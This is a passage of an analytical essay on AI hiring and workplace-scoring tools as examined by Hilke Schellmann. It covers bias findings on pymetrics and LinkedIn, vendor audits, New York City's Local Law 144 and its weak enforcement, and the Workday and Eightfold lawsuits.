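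The cause was candidates' behaviour, because the engine ranked them partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or respond to a recruiter. According to John Jersin, a former LinkedIn vice president, men are more likely to apply for jobs beyond their qualifications, while women tend to apply only where they meet the requirements. Men also list more skills in which they have little proficiency, and often engage more aggressively with recruiters. An engine that learns from these habits can recommend more senior jobs to a man than to an equally qualified woman, who then never sees the postings.

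In 2018 LinkedIn deployed a second algorithm, which ensures that its recommendations include a representative distribution of men and women. This corrects the gender balance but doesn't by itself help a qualified person who rarely clicks on anything. Monster also used behavioural data but had no such correction. It tried to attract a diverse range of users and relied on employers to report whether the candidates it sent were representative. ZipRecruiter said it ignored names and classified people by 64 other types of information, including geography, which can act as a proxy for race.

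The LinkedIn case is stronger evidence than most of the résumé examples because the company is named and a former executive explained the fault. It also differs from Willner's experience in that the company that built the tool found the problem itself. But LinkedIn didn't disclose enough for outsiders to measure how well its correction worked.

### Balloons and space bars

The game-based tests that Schellmann tried look like 1990s arcade games. In one, she earned money each time she pumped up a virtual balloon and had to cash out before it burst. The game is supposed to measure appetite for risk. Someone who stops early may be cautious or may not care about imaginary money, and Schellmann doubts that the result carries over to real risks.

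The vendor of the space-bar game claimed that fast tapping showed "processing speed" and creativity, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Algorithm*. An applicant with a motor disability could think quickly and still score poorly, even for a job that involves no fast typing.

US law requires employers to make sure that a test measures the skills the job requires and not a disability. They must also offer reasonable accommodation, such as a human interviewer for someone with a speech impairment. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) notes that applicants often don't know enough about a test to judge whether they need an accommodation. Vocational counsellors who work with disabled people told Schellmann that they had never heard back when they asked for one. Their experience may not be representative of employers in general, but an applicant who gets no answer has to either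 take the unsuitable test or give up the job.

Checking the scores for disability bias is harder than checking them for sex or race bias. Disabilities vary so much that two autistic applicants may play the same game quite differently, and a vendor may have data on few people like either of them.

The best recent evidence on game-based tests concerns race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that passed through the vendor pymetrics from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, it didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, which employers typically rejected.

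Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above four-fifths. But overall rates can hide disparities within individual positions. If software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still match. When the researchers looked at each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants by the four-fifths standard, to a statistically significant degree. About a quarter of applications from Black candidates went to those positions. These disparities occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built.

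So large-scale data supports Schellmann's claim that vendors' assurances about bias can be wrong. The share of affected positions is much lower than Scott's five out of five, although the researchers tested for only one kind of problem and Scott examined résumés. They didn't test whether the games predict job performance, so their findings don't address Schellmann's doubts about the balloon game.

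The study also bears on her argument about scale. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions were independent and every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would be rejected all four times (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's gameplay for 330 days, so a bad afternoon or trouble playing a game with their hands could count against them in every application during that time.

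A weak candidate should fail more often than a strong one, so repeated rejection isn't necessarily an error. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which other researchers sent fictional résumés to 108 large US companies, and found no excess of repeated rejections there. But those résumés were meant to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every employer to turn down. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

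### Scoring people who already have the job

Employers have more data on their staff than on applicants, and Schellmann reports that they use it for more than its original purpose. For example, the key tags that open office doors also record who came in and when, and companies have used those records in decisions about promotions and layoffs. The records measure attendance rather than work, and caregivers and people with disabilities may come in less often while getting just as much done.

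Software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements measures activity. That may be a fair approximation of output for data entry, but a lawyer reading a contract or a programmer thinking about a bug hardly touches the keyboard. Such monitoring has spread from warehouses and delivery driving to lawyers, coders and medical staff. Workers respond by finding ways to inflate their scores, such as using a mouse jiggler, which moves the cursor while they are away. On TED Radio Hour, a worker named Emily Smith described the anxiety of having software time every file review and break.

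Flight-risk software predicts who is likely to quit, using patterns among people who quit earlier. Even a fairly accurate prediction can mislead a manager about individuals. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 employees will leave within a year, and the software flags 80% of them along with 20% of those who would stay. It flags 80 future leavers and 180 others, so 69% of the people on the list would have stayed. If a manager then passes them over for promotion, some may leave for that reason, and the software will seem to have been right. The likelihood of leaving is also a poor measure of how well someone works, since good employees often have the most offers.

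Sentiment analysis classifies the mood of what employees write on work computers, and related products analyse video meetings to identify who talks most or who might be a bully. A message about a broken product may be full of negative words because its author is doing the job properly. Someone who talks a lot in a meeting may be domineering, or may have been presenting.

The clearest case of a score affecting someone's job is that of a British make-up artist whom Schellmann calls Lizzie. When the pandemic closed shops, her employer announced layoffs and asked staff to reapply through a one-way video interview. Lizzie wasn't worried, because she had done such an interview when the company first hired her. This time she lost her job, and a manager told her it was because of her low score. She later learned that the score was between 0 and 33, the lowest band. She appealed unsuccessfully, then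 sued with two colleagues, and the three settled.

TED Radio Hour didn't name the employer, but the details match a case in Personnel Today's *Estée Lauder staff win payout after being 'sacked by algorithm'* (2022). HireVue's software assessed three make-up artists, one of them called Lizzie, at the Estée Lauder subsidiary MAC. It analysed their expressions and the content of their answers. The questions were about applying make-up, which the women said would have been easier to demonstrate than to describe. None had previously received a warning about her performance.

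Estée Lauder denied that an algorithm had made the decision. It said facial recognition accounted for 0.25% of the assessment, and that performance data and other feedback made up most of it. The 0.25% covers only facial recognition, so it doesn't show how much the interview as a whole counted. The interview could have decided the outcome even if it counted for less than half of the assessment. If it made up 30%, for example, scoring 20 instead of 80 on it would lower an employee's total by 18 points out of 100, enough to decide between colleagues with similar records. Because the parties settled out of court, no judge ruled on whether the interview had measured anything relevant to the job. Lizzie never found out whether her score was the result of a technical error.

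## Her calls for audits and regulation, and what followed, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, HireVue announced the results of an outside audit of its software. Pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests, had commissioned another from researchers at Northeastern University. Schellmann examined both for MIT Technology Review that February. *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There's No Easy Fix* warned that audits may miss some kinds of bias and may not be able to verify that a tool picks the best candidates, according to We Count's summary of the article.

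### Audits that vendors commission

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), founded by Cathy O'Neil. HireVue's press release quoted ORCAA as finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But The Markup reported in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that ORCAA had looked only at a test for early-career candidates, and hadn't examined the code or the training data. ORCAA had interviewed HireVue's staff, customers, job candidates and outside experts about their concerns.

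Audit interviews can uncover problems that statistics miss. Lindsey Zuloaga of HireVue told Kahn that some groups may be less comfortable than others with a software interview, so the company's data might contain a hidden selection bias. If those people drop out early, comparing the scores of everyone who finished won't reveal the bias. But audit interviews about one product couldn't show that HireVue's software as a whole worked as advertised. HireVue replied that its press release had stated the limited scope, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that HireVue had not restricted the auditors' access. O'Neil said she couldn't comment.

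The pymetrics audit went much deeper into the software. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the auditors read the source code and analysed the company's data to answer five questions, all about whether pymetrics kept its own promises on fairness. Pymetrics had promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. It tested each model on past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal proportions from each demographic group. It compared the groups' pass rates at the 50th and 70th percentile cutoffs, and deployed nothing if no model satisfied the rule. The auditors found that the code did all this correctly and that pymetrics had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and manipulation.

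They didn't examine how the models treated real applicants after deployment. Bommasani and colleagues later did, and found positions for which the models disadvantaged Black applicants by the four-fifths standard. Both findings can be right, because the people who apply for a particular job may play the games differently from a balanced sample of past players. None of the five questions concerned whether the games predict job performance.

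Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, although, according to the paper, they didn't alter the methods or results. The Northeastern team kept the right to publish whatever it found, and it released its contract and budget. Other auditors have had less freedom. Rumman Chowdhury, then Twitter's director of machine learning ethics, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before release. O'Neil said she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared learning of a problem they couldn't fix.

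Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity launched an audit certification course, dismissed the HireVue and pymetrics reports as "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). This seems too harsh on the pymetrics audit, since an uninvited tester could not have read the code. Schellmann and her co-authors, by contrast, audited personality-prediction software without the vendors' cooperation in order to stay independent.

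### The New York City bill

On March 17, 2021, The New York Times published "We Need Laws to Take On Racism and Sexism in Hiring Technology". Schellmann wrote it with Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at NYU. The city council was considering a bill that would make vendors audit their tools for bias. According to Keller (2021), in *Op-ed Proposes Measures to Mitigate Bias*, the three writers asked the council to:

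- cover all automated hiring tools used in the city;
- require vendors to tell candidates in advance how a tool would screen them;
- require public disclosure of the audit results.

Fast Company's *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring* (2021) argued that auditing wasn't ready to become a legal requirement and called instead for a moratorium on AI hiring tools. It compared passing an audit to calling a car safe because the engine runs well.

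The council passed Local Law 144 late that year, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. It applies to employers rather than vendors, because the city has no regulatory power over software companies based elsewhere. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool and the characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

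Schellmann and her co-authors got the publication and notice requirements they wanted, but not the wide scope. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Nicholas Anway writes on the labor-law blog OnLabor that Givens's organisation argued the council had greatly weakened the bill. Anway also credits the law to advocacy by civil rights groups, so the law's overlap with the article doesn't show that the article influenced the council.

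Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé screener. One gives the screener's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one, and an applicant can't tell which employer is which.

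### What a New York audit measures

The required statistic is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, this is each group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for the same ratio.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large disparity if the employer's cutoff is elsewhere. In an invented example, 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a women-to-men ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

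The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audits need not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and they may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The NYCLU, the New York affiliate of the ACLU, points out that the audits also don't evaluate whether a tool works as advertised or measures abilities relevant to the job, a question Schellmann had asked in most of her own tests.

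In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed 116 audits published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough data from real applicants, and some used scores from a random number generator. They may also pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses.

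Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. These findings can both be true because those reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 4% of ratios were low and spread at random, about 70% of such reports would include at least one low ratio.

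Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants are unidentified, then the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

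if all the unidentified applicants belong to that group. Say the tool selected 40 of 80 applicants known to be Black, and another 40 applicants didn't state their race. The reported rate is 0.50, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67. If the highest group's rate is also 0.50, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.67 instead of the reported 1.00.

On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. That share is still high enough that a published ratio of, say, 0.85 isn't very reassuring.

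### Few audits, and one violation found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, since they might not have used a covered tool, might have decided that theirs was exempt, or might have sent the notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

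Employers are not very reliable judges of whether their tools automate decisions. The New World's *Should robots decide whether or not you get a job?* reports a survey by Britain's data protection regulator in which most employers with AI tools denied automating any decisions, including some that did. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published audit with bad ratios could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination suit.

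The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

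The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But the department declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had identified. Better handling of complaints won't achieve much if applicants don't know that a tool scored them. DLA Piper expects tougher enforcement, but given these refusals, I doubt it will go very far.

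### What she asked for in 2024

By the time *The Algorithm* came out in January 2024, Schellmann wanted more than bias audits. She told Knight Science Journalism that she hoped lawmakers would require transparency about training data and technical reports, in which vendors describe how they built and validated a tool. Such reports would cover the validity evidence that New York's audits leave out. She also wanted outside testers to have access to data, and advised employers to try to trick a tool before using it. An employer could do this in an afternoon, for instance by answering in the wrong language, though passing this test wouldn't show that the tool picks good candidates.

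Schellmann was less sure who should do the official testing. In the Guardian she said governments would ideally test the tools before they are sold, but in WIRED she said governments might not have the capacity. New York's experience supports that doubt, since the city struggled even to check published summaries. Her alternative was a nonprofit testing body, for which she had seed funding. It is unclear whether it ever began testing.

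Vendors object that openness would expose trade secrets. The pymetrics audit offers a partial answer, because the researchers signed a non-disclosure agreement covering the code but could still publish their findings. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any tests they like through an online interface without seeing the model's internal parameters. Both arrangements would let outsiders check a vendor's claims, though neither would give the public the training data.

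Regulation can also drive employers away from the tools. Some in New York stopped using them even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces the software, and no law makes employers publish audits of their human recruiters. Frida Polli, pymetrics' co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that "most common hiring practices fail the 4/5ths rule". A recruiter told The New World that when he automated the hiring of hospital workers, the number of women and ethnic minorities rose overnight. Polli and the recruiter sell or use the tools, but it is fair to ask how the tools compare with human hiring, and Schellmann has asked for that comparison herself.

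### Rules outside New York City

A 2019 Illinois law requires employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and get the applicant's consent. It doesn't require them to consider applicants who refuse, as Anway notes. A broader Illinois law, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to disclose its use. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring decisions and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Colorado's new AI hiring law takes effect on January 1, 2027, OnLabor reported. New York state legislators have proposed closing the city law's loophole and letting applicants sue vendors as well as employers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*.

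The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk and imposes requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements are closer to Schellmann's request for technical reports than anything in Local Law 144. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act's ban on software that infers emotions in the workplace, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, has applied since February 2025. In Britain, by contrast, The New World reports that a 2025 law made it easier for employers to reject applicants without a human seeing the application.

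US federal policy has also moved away from the regulation she called for. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A December 2025 order called for challenges to state AI laws, on the grounds that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Neither order stops applicants from suing on their own.

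### Mobley v. Workday

In early 2024, Schellmann remarked that legal liability for these tools was untested, but a suit that could test it was already in court. Derek Mobley had sued Workday, a large supplier of human-resources software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Employment law mostly concerns employers, and Workday hadn't rejected him for a job at Workday itself, so his lawyers argued that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on that theory.

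In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, Workday also failed to get claims under California law dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The California-based company had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of every state and country instead.

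None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says employers make the decisions, each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

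That last comparison is weak evidence about discrimination. Rejection and silence are the usual results of applying for jobs, so finding both at every employer doesn't show that the rates were equal, or that they were equal across races or ages. But the comparison does raise a real difficulty for the plaintiffs because, if the counts are right, fewer than one in five of those employers had switched on the software at issue. Workday also says that the data it handed over contains no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation.

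Applicants can't reasonably be expected to prove that a tool scored them, because only Workday and its customers have the records. The case could reveal which employers used which features, whom the software scored, and how the scores differed by group. The filings already show that two companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, but a settlement could keep the rest private. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

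### The Eightfold case

Two applicants sued Eightfold, another vendor, in California in January 2026. They argue that Eightfold's assessments of applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that governs credit reports and background checks. The Act gives people the right to see such a report and dispute mistakes in it. This claim doesn't require the applicants to prove discrimination. Eightfold denies the allegations and told The New World that it couldn't comment on whether it had tested its algorithms for fairness.

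If the applicants win, people could see what the software had recorded about them and correct mistakes, such as a score based on someone else's work history, perhaps before an employer rejected them. They still wouldn't learn whether the scores predict job performance or how they differ by race.
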